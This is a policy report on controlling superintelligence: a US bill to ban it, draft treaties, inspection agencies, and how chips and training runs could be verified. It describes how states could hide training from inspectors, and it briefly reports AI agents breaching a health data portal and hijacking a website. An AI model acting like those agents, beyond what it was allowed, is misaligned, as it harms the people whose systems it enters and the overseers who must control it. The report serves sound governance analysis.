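The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go beyond duties and liability by making it a crime to build certain systems, but its sponsors have described those systems in different ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, defines superintelligence to include any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their announcement of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the United States government.

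The earlier definition would arguably ban a system that does a wide range of office work only as well as a typical employee, while the later one would not. Neither version makes clear whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best expert in each field, so the ban could apply years before anyone built superintelligence in the usual sense.

The bill would also ban systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Testing for these abilities is easier than testing for general superiority to people, and would let officials act earlier. But some products already on sale might have them. Anthropic could not rule out the first ability in Claude Opus 4, and language models can produce deceptive text. Officials would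 need to set a limit for each ability, which brings back the measurement problem that a ban was meant to avoid.

Other advanced development would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's authorisation to develop qualifying models and its approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled. Unlike the state laws, the bill would therefore cover training and internal use as well as release.

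The penalties are the harshest in any proposal described here. A company could lose its assets and face the sponsors' "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms apply to reckless violations by certain company decision-makers and by people outside companies. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, so an executive who sincerely misjudged a model might escape conviction. The threat would work best if the law also required tests whose results executives could not claim to have missed.

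Some AI company employees support the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred a more measured approach.

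The bill has not left committee, according to Tom's Guide. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will have more power in the new Congress, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber. He told the United Nations in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence".

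### Repeal and relocation

A later Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban, since no Congress can bind its successors. Repeal is still much harder than revoking an executive order, because it needs a majority in both chambers and usually the president's signature. A hostile government can more easily weaken a law by cutting the enforcing agency's budget, leaving its senior posts empty or declining to bring cases.

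Legislators can also weaken a law before it takes effect. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Congress could override the remaining state laws. According to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, cited by Common Dreams, Anthropic's lobbyists in October promoted an industry draft that would have overridden some of these laws. The draft would also have let the federal government block a model only if it posed an imminent and catastrophic danger.

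The Sherman Act has lasted 136 years, through many governments that had little interest in enforcing it, partly because states and injured customers, as well as the Justice Department, can sue under it. An AI law that let states and independent evaluators sue would likewise be harder to neglect, though it would also invite more weak lawsuits.

Casar also acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement because they fear that development would move abroad. A company cannot easily move its largest data centres, and many of its staff would not want to relocate. It could more easily build its next data centre in a country with looser rules and keep its headquarters where it is. A law that applied to the company's training runs anywhere in the world would discourage this, but it would not affect foreign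 developers.

A government has some influence over foreign developers because it controls access to its market. The European Union applies its rules to any company that offers a model there, wherever it trained the model, and few large developers want to give up the European market. This gives the EU no influence over a developer with nothing to sell, such as a foreign state laboratory building a superintelligence for its own use. The AI Act also does not cover systems built exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

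## International agreements and how they would be checked and enforced

An international agreement could extend limits on AI to foreign companies and state laboratories, which company promises and national laws mostly cannot reach. By December 2026 no agreement limited the development of superintelligence. The United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks and to warn each other of incidents, and Britain was seeking a pact among the members of the G20, a forum of large economies. Researchers had proposed much stronger measures, ranging from an inspection agency to a worldwide halt.

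### What a lasting agreement would need

The six questions asked of other arrangements have more demanding answers when the parties are states. An agreement has to bind the armed forces and intelligence services of every state that could host a dangerous project, because an exemption for national security would cover the laboratories that rivals fear most. It has to limit something outsiders can measure, such as the number of chips, which inspectors can check more easily than an AI system's intelligence. Each state needs its own means of checking, because rivals will not take one another's word. Members need to agree on penalties in advance, or a state that cheats can keep working while they argue about how to respond. States outside the agreement need a reason to join, such as access to chips they could not otherwise buy.

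How long an agreement lasts depends on how it handles revision, withdrawal and the end of restrictions. A limit on training compute permits more capable models every year as algorithms improve, so somebody must be able to tighten it faster than governments can ratify an amendment.

A state can get around even a well-chosen notice period by preparing in secret. Suppose a state needs 12 months to build a dangerous system and must give three months' notice before leaving a treaty. If it works in secret for ten months before giving notice, it will finish the system before the notice period ends. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring a departing state to surrender the chips and equipment it acquired as a member.

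Members also need to agree on what would justify lifting the restrictions. Otherwise, impatient states may leave because they see no end to the restrictions, and cautious ones may never agree that it is safe to proceed.

### The draft by MIRI researchers

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, but let people keep using existing models. They acknowledged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign it.

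The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others. The council could make new decisions only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the system from day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits on computing or research immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The draft could therefore allow a faster response to a sudden discovery than most treaties do, although either country could still block a lasting change.

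| Provision | Figure in the draft |
|---|---|
| Ban on training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP |
| Approval and monitoring of training | Above 10²² FLOP |
| Largest group of chips allowed outside monitored sites | 16 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 |
| Deadline for registering larger groups and moving them to monitored sites | 120 days |
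| Updates to each country's register | At least every 90 days |
| Notice before moving chips | 14 days |

The ban on training is much stricter than current law. It starts at a tenth of the compute that triggers the European Union's heaviest duties and a hundredth of California's threshold, and neither law forbids training above its threshold. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because they wanted to leave a margin for better algorithms.

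For a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute it needed. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the training in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could pause the training if the model showed worrying abilities, and could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

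The draft would let companies keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are. Officials would track new chips from the factory onwards. This tracking depends on Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Because China claims Taiwan and would not accept it as an equal party, the draft suggests that Taiwan accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

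Limits on research are the most intrusive part of the agreement. The technical body could monitor or ban work that made general-purpose training much more efficient, improved AI chips or let developers train models outside monitored sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Without these limits, a cap on compute would weaken every year, because dangerous capabilities would take less and less compute to develop. There is a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. A ban on AI research would affect a much more open field, where researchers are used to publishing their work.

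Members would respond to a violation with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. They would also promise to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures against states that had never joined. The draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Members therefore wouldn't have to prove intent, but a dispute about record-keeping could become a reason for an attack. The draft includes a process for resolving disputes, partly to prevent this.

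Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the halt open to debate. They suggest a field of alignment research with a record of solving problems over several years, agreement among experts that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. None of these conditions is quantified, so the two powers would have to judge whether they had been met. If either was unconvinced, the halt would continue. The draft would also let the council cap chip production and require its consent for any sale of chipmaking equipment, so that no state could build up its capacity as a member and then withdraw.

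Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because, in August 2025, they did not think that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption is now doubtful, because METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI was contributing substantially to AI research by late 2026. A state could now use existing models for forbidden research inside a monitored data centre, without training anything. To prevent this, inspectors would have to examine what people use models for, which is much more invasive than monitoring training. Scher and colleagues warned that delay would make more invasive checks necessary.

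### An agency, a joint project or the threat of sabotage

Other designs would let some development continue. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Their agency would oversee projects above a threshold of capability or resources. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and limit how widely a developer releases a system. It would leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

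The comparison with the IAEA is imperfect because an AI agency would have to decide whether a new system was safe, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The IAEA mainly checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material, and it has a rough threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as enough for a bomb. An AI agency could check computing limits in much the same way, but that would bring it closer to the MIRI draft.

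A joint international project would remove the need to judge many developers. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else. They did not try to work out how to enforce the moratorium or whether it was politically feasible. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Its Baruch Plan would have given an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because America would have kept its bombs until the system was running. China might object in the same way to a project that American companies entered with a lead.

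Members of a joint project would no longer have to race one another, as long as none of them copied the technology and left. They would still need to look for secret projects elsewhere, so a joint project would require nearly as much inspection as a halt to development.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes an approach that needs no treaty. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would try to dominate the others this way. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and argue that it already describes the position of the major powers. They recommend that states make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and build data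 centres away from cities.

This approach lets states act on their own fears without waiting for agreement. But a rival must recognise the dangerous project in time, and a breakthrough in algorithms may leave no sign visible to satellites. If the rival strikes too early, it may start a war over an ordinary commercial model. A nuclear power might also doubt that another would bomb its data centres. Inspections would make the threat less dangerous, because a state that could see what its rival was doing would have less reason to strike on suspicion.

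| Design | What developers could still do | Who would check | What would follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Run existing models and train small ones | American and Chinese inspectors, a technical body, national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Inspection agency | Build advanced systems that met its standards | International inspectors | Restrictions on release; other penalties undecided |
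| Joint project | Build advanced AI only inside the project | Member states | Undecided |
| Threatened sabotage | Whatever rivals tolerated | Intelligence agencies | Cyberattacks, then physical strikes |

### Finding the chips

All these designs depend on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors would start with chipmakers' and distributors' sales records, then compare them with owners' declarations, power consumption and satellite images. New chips are easier to follow, because only a few factories make them and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines those factories need. China's growing chip industry makes tracking harder, and smugglers have already moved some chips to unknown locations.

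Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. The table combines these judgments with how long training would take on each number of chips, using their assumption that the chips run at half their maximum speed.

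| H100s at a secret site | Could others find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Perhaps not | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Very likely | 3 hours | 12 days |

A treaty could therefore detect secret training at the scale of recent frontier models much more reliably than it could enforce the draft's limit. A hidden site of 1,000 chips could break that limit in under two weeks. A single violation might not matter much, since a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP was not dangerous in 2025, but such a site would become a serious threat if better algorithms made training at that scale dangerous.

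### Checking what the chips do

Once officials have found a data centre, inspectors can check the chips against the register, seal equipment and install cameras. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites around the world. Measuring electricity use and network traffic would give further clues about how the chips are being used. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also make large-scale training impractical by connecting the chips with slow cables.

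Inspectors would ask the operator to declare every job and keep a tamper-proof record. They would then pick pieces of the record at random, repeat the calculations on equipment that both sides trusted, and compare the results. If an operator disguised a forbidden training run in 300 pieces of the record, and inspectors checked 1 per cent of all pieces, their chance of catching at least one false entry would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The trusted equipment could stay inside the data centre and report only whether the results matched, so that inspectors did not obtain trade or military secrets.

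These checks work only for declared chips. To find hidden ones, states would rely on spies, intercepted messages, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, few enough for governments to notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. If 200 people worked on such a project and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent. The chance could be far lower in a country that imprisoned informers' families.

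A state might also demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site it suspects. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council approve these inspections but requires consensus for the council's new decisions. Unless the detailed rules made an exception, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

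### What is ready and what could escape

States could begin to check compliance using inspectors, seals, cameras and sales records, none of which needs new technology. They could also switch off any chips they could not check, which would be expensive but easy to confirm.

Remote monitoring of chips is not ready. A chip could in principle report its own location and activity, but a state that controls the hardware could tamper with it. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that chips secure enough for this would take two to five years to develop. Replacing existing chips might take another four years, though they think adding devices to chips already under supervision could take one or two. They had seen no significant progress in the year after those estimates appeared. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates which country a chip is in from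 the delay in its signals. The software may help against smugglers, but a government determined to hide a project would not install it.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues are cautiously hopeful that international agreements on AI can be verified. *Verifying international agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. But many of the technologies have not been built or thoroughly tested, and the study covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips.

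Training spread across many sites is harder to detect. The MIRI draft would allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and one such group would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Fifty groups, worth about $25 million in total, could reach it in about 15 days if linking them caused no loss of efficiency. The draft forbids owners to link them, but an inspector who visited one site would see only a permitted number of chips.

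They would lose some efficiency because ordinary internet connections are slow, but researchers are reducing that loss. In 2023 a Google DeepMind team described a method, DiLoCo, that let separate groups of chips train a model together while exchanging 500 times less data. The following year the start-up Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers across three continents. That training run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to need approval under the MIRI draft but well below the threshold for its outright ban. Distributed training runs are still much smaller than frontier runs, but a treaty could rely on that gap for a few years at most, unless it also restricted research on these methods.

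### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. Most of them promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty helped by making secret programmes riskier and more expensive, though American and Soviet protection also gave many allies less reason to want a bomb.

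North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. Samples taken by inspectors in 1992 suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA asked to see two more sites, and in March 1993 North Korea gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel and the promise of new reactors.

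The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice a decade earlier. The treaty's members have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a party. The UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

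The inspections worked in this case, since they revealed the discrepancy more than 14 years before the test. The members failed to agree on an effective response, partly because an attack could have started a war on the Korean peninsula and China did not want North Korea to collapse. Members of an AI agreement with the same weakness would have much less time to respond. North Korea carried out its first test three years and nine months after it withdrew. In the same length of time, AI went from the models of early 2023 to those that alarmed their own developers in late 2026. A state leaving an AI agreement should therefore lose access to chips as soon as it gives notice, without another vote.

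### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and bans biological weapons entirely, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its programme, and its officials thought such weapons had little military value, so they did not insist on checks.

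The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. It used a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover, and tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove what had happened. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

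Whistleblowers are therefore unreliable where the state controls travel and punishes dissent. In the earlier calculation, a project with 200 workers would probably be exposed within a year, but the Soviet programme had far more workers and kept most of its secrets for about 15 years. China is more open to the world than the Soviet Union was, and many of its AI researchers have worked abroad, but the state would staff a secret military project with people it could watch.

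Inspections might have helped, though less than in the nuclear case, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons and quickly destroy the evidence. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. American and Chinese AI companies would make the same complaint about inspectors in their data centres.

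AI development is currently more like the nuclear case than the biological one, because frontier training needs thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity. If small groups of ordinary chips become sufficient for that training, AI will be more like biology, and an agreement that relied only on counting chips would fail even with perfect inspections.

### Diplomacy between the United States and China

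*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement. They did agree to a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls them the "AI Dialogue". The American name does not mean the two countries are negotiating limits on superintelligence.

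Trump and Xi each made a statement about AI that commits no one to very much. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

The channel could still be useful, because without a prompt warning a government might mistake an accident involving an AI agent for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to tell each other. An agent breaking into computers in the other country would be an obvious trigger. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. However,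 the governments can warn each other only as quickly as companies report incidents, and OpenAI knew for weeks that its agents had hijacked a German website before the public found out.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would help with later verification, because inspectors need tests that both countries accept. It is unclear whether the officials' dialogue took place in November as planned.

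Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Nobody has defined a "major" operation or "involved", so a commander who approved a machine's plan after a few seconds might satisfy the understanding. Compliance would also be almost impossible to check from outside. In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower point, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

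The United States and China continued to compete over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The restrictions also give China a reason to build a chip industry that inspectors would find harder to track.

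The relationship between the US and China depends heavily on Presidents Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi that their countries would never fall out while both men held power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump leaves office in January 2029. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, though the two expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

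### The Manchester Compact and the United Nations

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it.

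Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which was to publish proposed standards before the Miami meeting. Few countries could develop their own tests. Even the institute's American counterpart has only about an eighth of its budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

The compact would do more for transparency than for restraint. The announcement does not propose a limit on capability or compute, an international inspectorate or a penalty. The Manchester summit is also not until 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait that long to act.

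The G20's advantage is that its members include the United States, China and most other important AI countries. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, studied 71 official G20 documents and found that none described AI governance as a race or a competition. He sees this as evidence that cooperation can survive rivalry elsewhere, but the evidence is weak because diplomats choose language that every member will sign. The G20's 2019 AI principles are not binding, and its members kept racing after adopting them.

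The United Nations has wider membership but less influence over developers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can impose rules. The Security Council can, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The UN's work may matter most for countries with no frontier developers. Business Standard's *An AI compact* (2025) cites a UN finding that seven countries take part in all the main AI governance initiatives and more than 100 take part in none.

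### Whether the great powers would agree before a crisis

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow, VOA reports. The United States is ahead, but China is near enough to think it can catch up. To go further, an American president would have to give up a lead, and a Chinese one would have to accept being second. Trump has said that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent considers the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

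Two past agreements give this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. Governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They may accept foreign inspectors for AI only after it has caused a major disaster.

Waiting for a catastrophe to prompt an agreement would be a poor plan. A loss of control over superintelligence might leave nobody able to negotiate, and a smaller disaster could make each side blame the other. States did agree to ban biological weapons without a biological catastrophe, although agreement was probably easier because the treaty left out inspections and they thought the weapons were of little use.

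Governments' positions can change quickly. Trump rejected guardrails in September, but after the Shenzhen meeting he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He did not say what kind. If both governments came to believe that they could not control a superintelligence, they would be in an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Inspections could provide much of that trust.

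If a crisis is likely to come before an agreement, governments should have a draft ready to sign. After Chernobyl, governments quickly adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents, partly because the IAEA had already written guidelines on the subject. Scher and colleagues likewise propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits as political support grows. The United States and China could test inspection equipment in a few data centres without agreeing to halt any AI development.

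### The danger of a strong global authority

An authority able to stop every dangerous project could also abuse its power. The MIRI draft discusses a mechanism that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. Two governments could threaten a shutdown to pressure a third. The authority would also know where the world's AI chips were and who could improve AI, which would help a government spy on its rivals or critics.

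Inspectors have been misused before. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had already accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports made it easier for other governments to believe the charge.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but think the alternative is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its builders could control it, but less so if superintelligence is decades away, because people would then live under the authority for a long time before it prevented anything.

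The danger also depends on the design. Under a halt, the governments in charge give up superintelligence along with everyone else. In a joint project they would own it, so an official who took over the project would gain far more than one who took over the inspectorate enforcing a halt. A joint project therefore needs the strongest protections against its own leaders, such as a rule that no single member can direct the system or take a copy of it.

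Inspections would be less open to abuse if equipment reported only whether a site had kept the rules. Switching off chips could require keys from several countries, and owners could appeal to judges whom the council did not appoint. The two-member council in the MIRI draft protects the United States and China somewhat from each other, but it doesn't protect smaller countries if the two act together. Adding members would help those countries but slow decisions.

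An expiry date would give weaker members some influence. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to demand disarmament in return for renewing it again, and many have since complained that the nuclear powers have done too little to disarm. An AI treaty could instead require its members to renew the authority's powers every five or ten years. The limits on dangerous development would need to stay in force during any dispute over renewal, because otherwise a state that wanted to race could prepare to start on the expiry date.

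## Whether voluntary restraint leads to binding rules or delays them

Voluntary restraint by AI companies could help bring about binding rules, or it could persuade governments that such rules are unnecessary. Both have happened in other fields. In five cases from biology, the chemical industry and nuclear technology, voluntary steps often shaped later rules and sometimes sped them up. But voluntary steps rarely produced a rule unless a government already had the power to impose one, or the participants stood to gain from binding everyone else.

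### The stepping-stone and substitute claims

The stepping-stone claim is that voluntary practice makes a law easier to write and pass. Legislators can see that the practice works and how much it burdens companies, and they can use the existing ways of measuring it. Companies that already carry the burden also have a reason to want their competitors to carry it. Amodei relies on this claim when he describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following the law he proposes, and says he hopes to formalise them over time.

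Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, adds that voluntary practices can gain some legal force through the courts before legislators act. When companies in an industry consistently take a precaution, a judge may treat it as what a reasonable company does, and a company that skips it could lose a negligence case. But Wildeford doubts that the usual path from custom to law is quick enough for AI, since aviation had decades to develop its standards. Industries on that path also learn from their disasters, which would be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam-safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911.

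On the view that voluntary promises substitute for laws, they make the problem look solved, so fewer people press for legislation, and they let companies choose terms they can easily meet. Seeking promises can also take up effort that would otherwise go into campaigning for legislation. After the Seoul summit of 2024, the Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued that persuading companies to adopt safety policies had brought diminishing returns and no longer deserved most of the AI safety movement's political energy.

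A reader of that newsletter replied that breaking a promise can hurt a company by making it look untrustworthy to officials and its own staff. If the company is publicly traded, shareholders may also claim that it misled them. Large organisations also find it hard to dismantle teams and procedures. These deterrents are real, but they did not stop OpenAI from disbanding its preparedness team, or Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, which it did nine months before its shares began trading.

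### How self-regulation can pre-empt a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why companies might restrain themselves to avoid a law, and when the public benefits. People who want a law must first spend time and money learning about the problem, organising and lobbying. If companies offer enough safeguards before the campaign starts, the law is no longer worth that effort.

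In a simplified version of the model, suppose a law would bring the public 10 units of benefit and campaigning for it would cost 4. The public's net gain would be 6, so companies can prevent the campaign by offering voluntary safeguards worth 6.

| Cost of campaigning | Public's net gain from a law | Voluntary safeguards needed to prevent the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
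| 10 or more | None | None |

Weaker safeguards cost the companies less than the ones a law would require. The companies also avoid the expense of fighting the campaign and the risk that the law turns out harsher than expected. The public is no worse off than it would be under the law, because saving the cost of campaigning makes up for the weaker safeguards. If the companies offer slightly more than the minimum, both sides gain.

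Companies offer the most when a campaign for regulation would be cheap and likely to succeed, and nothing when they face no threat. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence for this in data on toxic chemicals, where companies reduced their releases as the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, grew. People who want stronger voluntary commitments from AI companies should therefore keep campaigning for a law, even if they expect to lose.

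The public can lose if it misjudges how much the safeguards are worth. Safeguards that appear to be worth 6 will prevent the campaign in the second row, but if they are actually worth 2, the public is 4 units worse off than it would have been with the law. Outsiders can measure a factory's emissions much more easily than they can judge whether an AI company's internal controls work.

Companies can also withdraw their safeguards after the demand for a law has faded. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep it, but Anthropic could end its 14-day waiting period by issuing a memo. The public would then have to pay for a new campaign and go without protection until it succeeded. The bargain also leaves out people who could never have joined the campaign. If Americans settle for voluntary safeguards that suit them, people in other countries may still face a danger that an American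 law would have reduced.

### Whether promises reduce support for a law

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how easily companies can weaken the demand for regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

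*Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) found little evidence that corporate pledges reduce public support for regulation. It reports two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using real companies and real proposals. Hearing about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for bottle-deposit laws. Hearing about Walmart's efforts to limit an insecticide that harms bees raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Participants were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with lower support, but they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with higher support.

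Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry took part. They found no effect across all participants, and a fall of less than 2 points among those who had noticed the relevant information. Company promises are therefore unlikely to make voters give up on AI legislation. But they tested only the general public. Officials and activists have more influence over whether a bill advances, and these results don't contradict the evidence that promises affect them.

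### Five historical cases

| Case | Parties | Restraint | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
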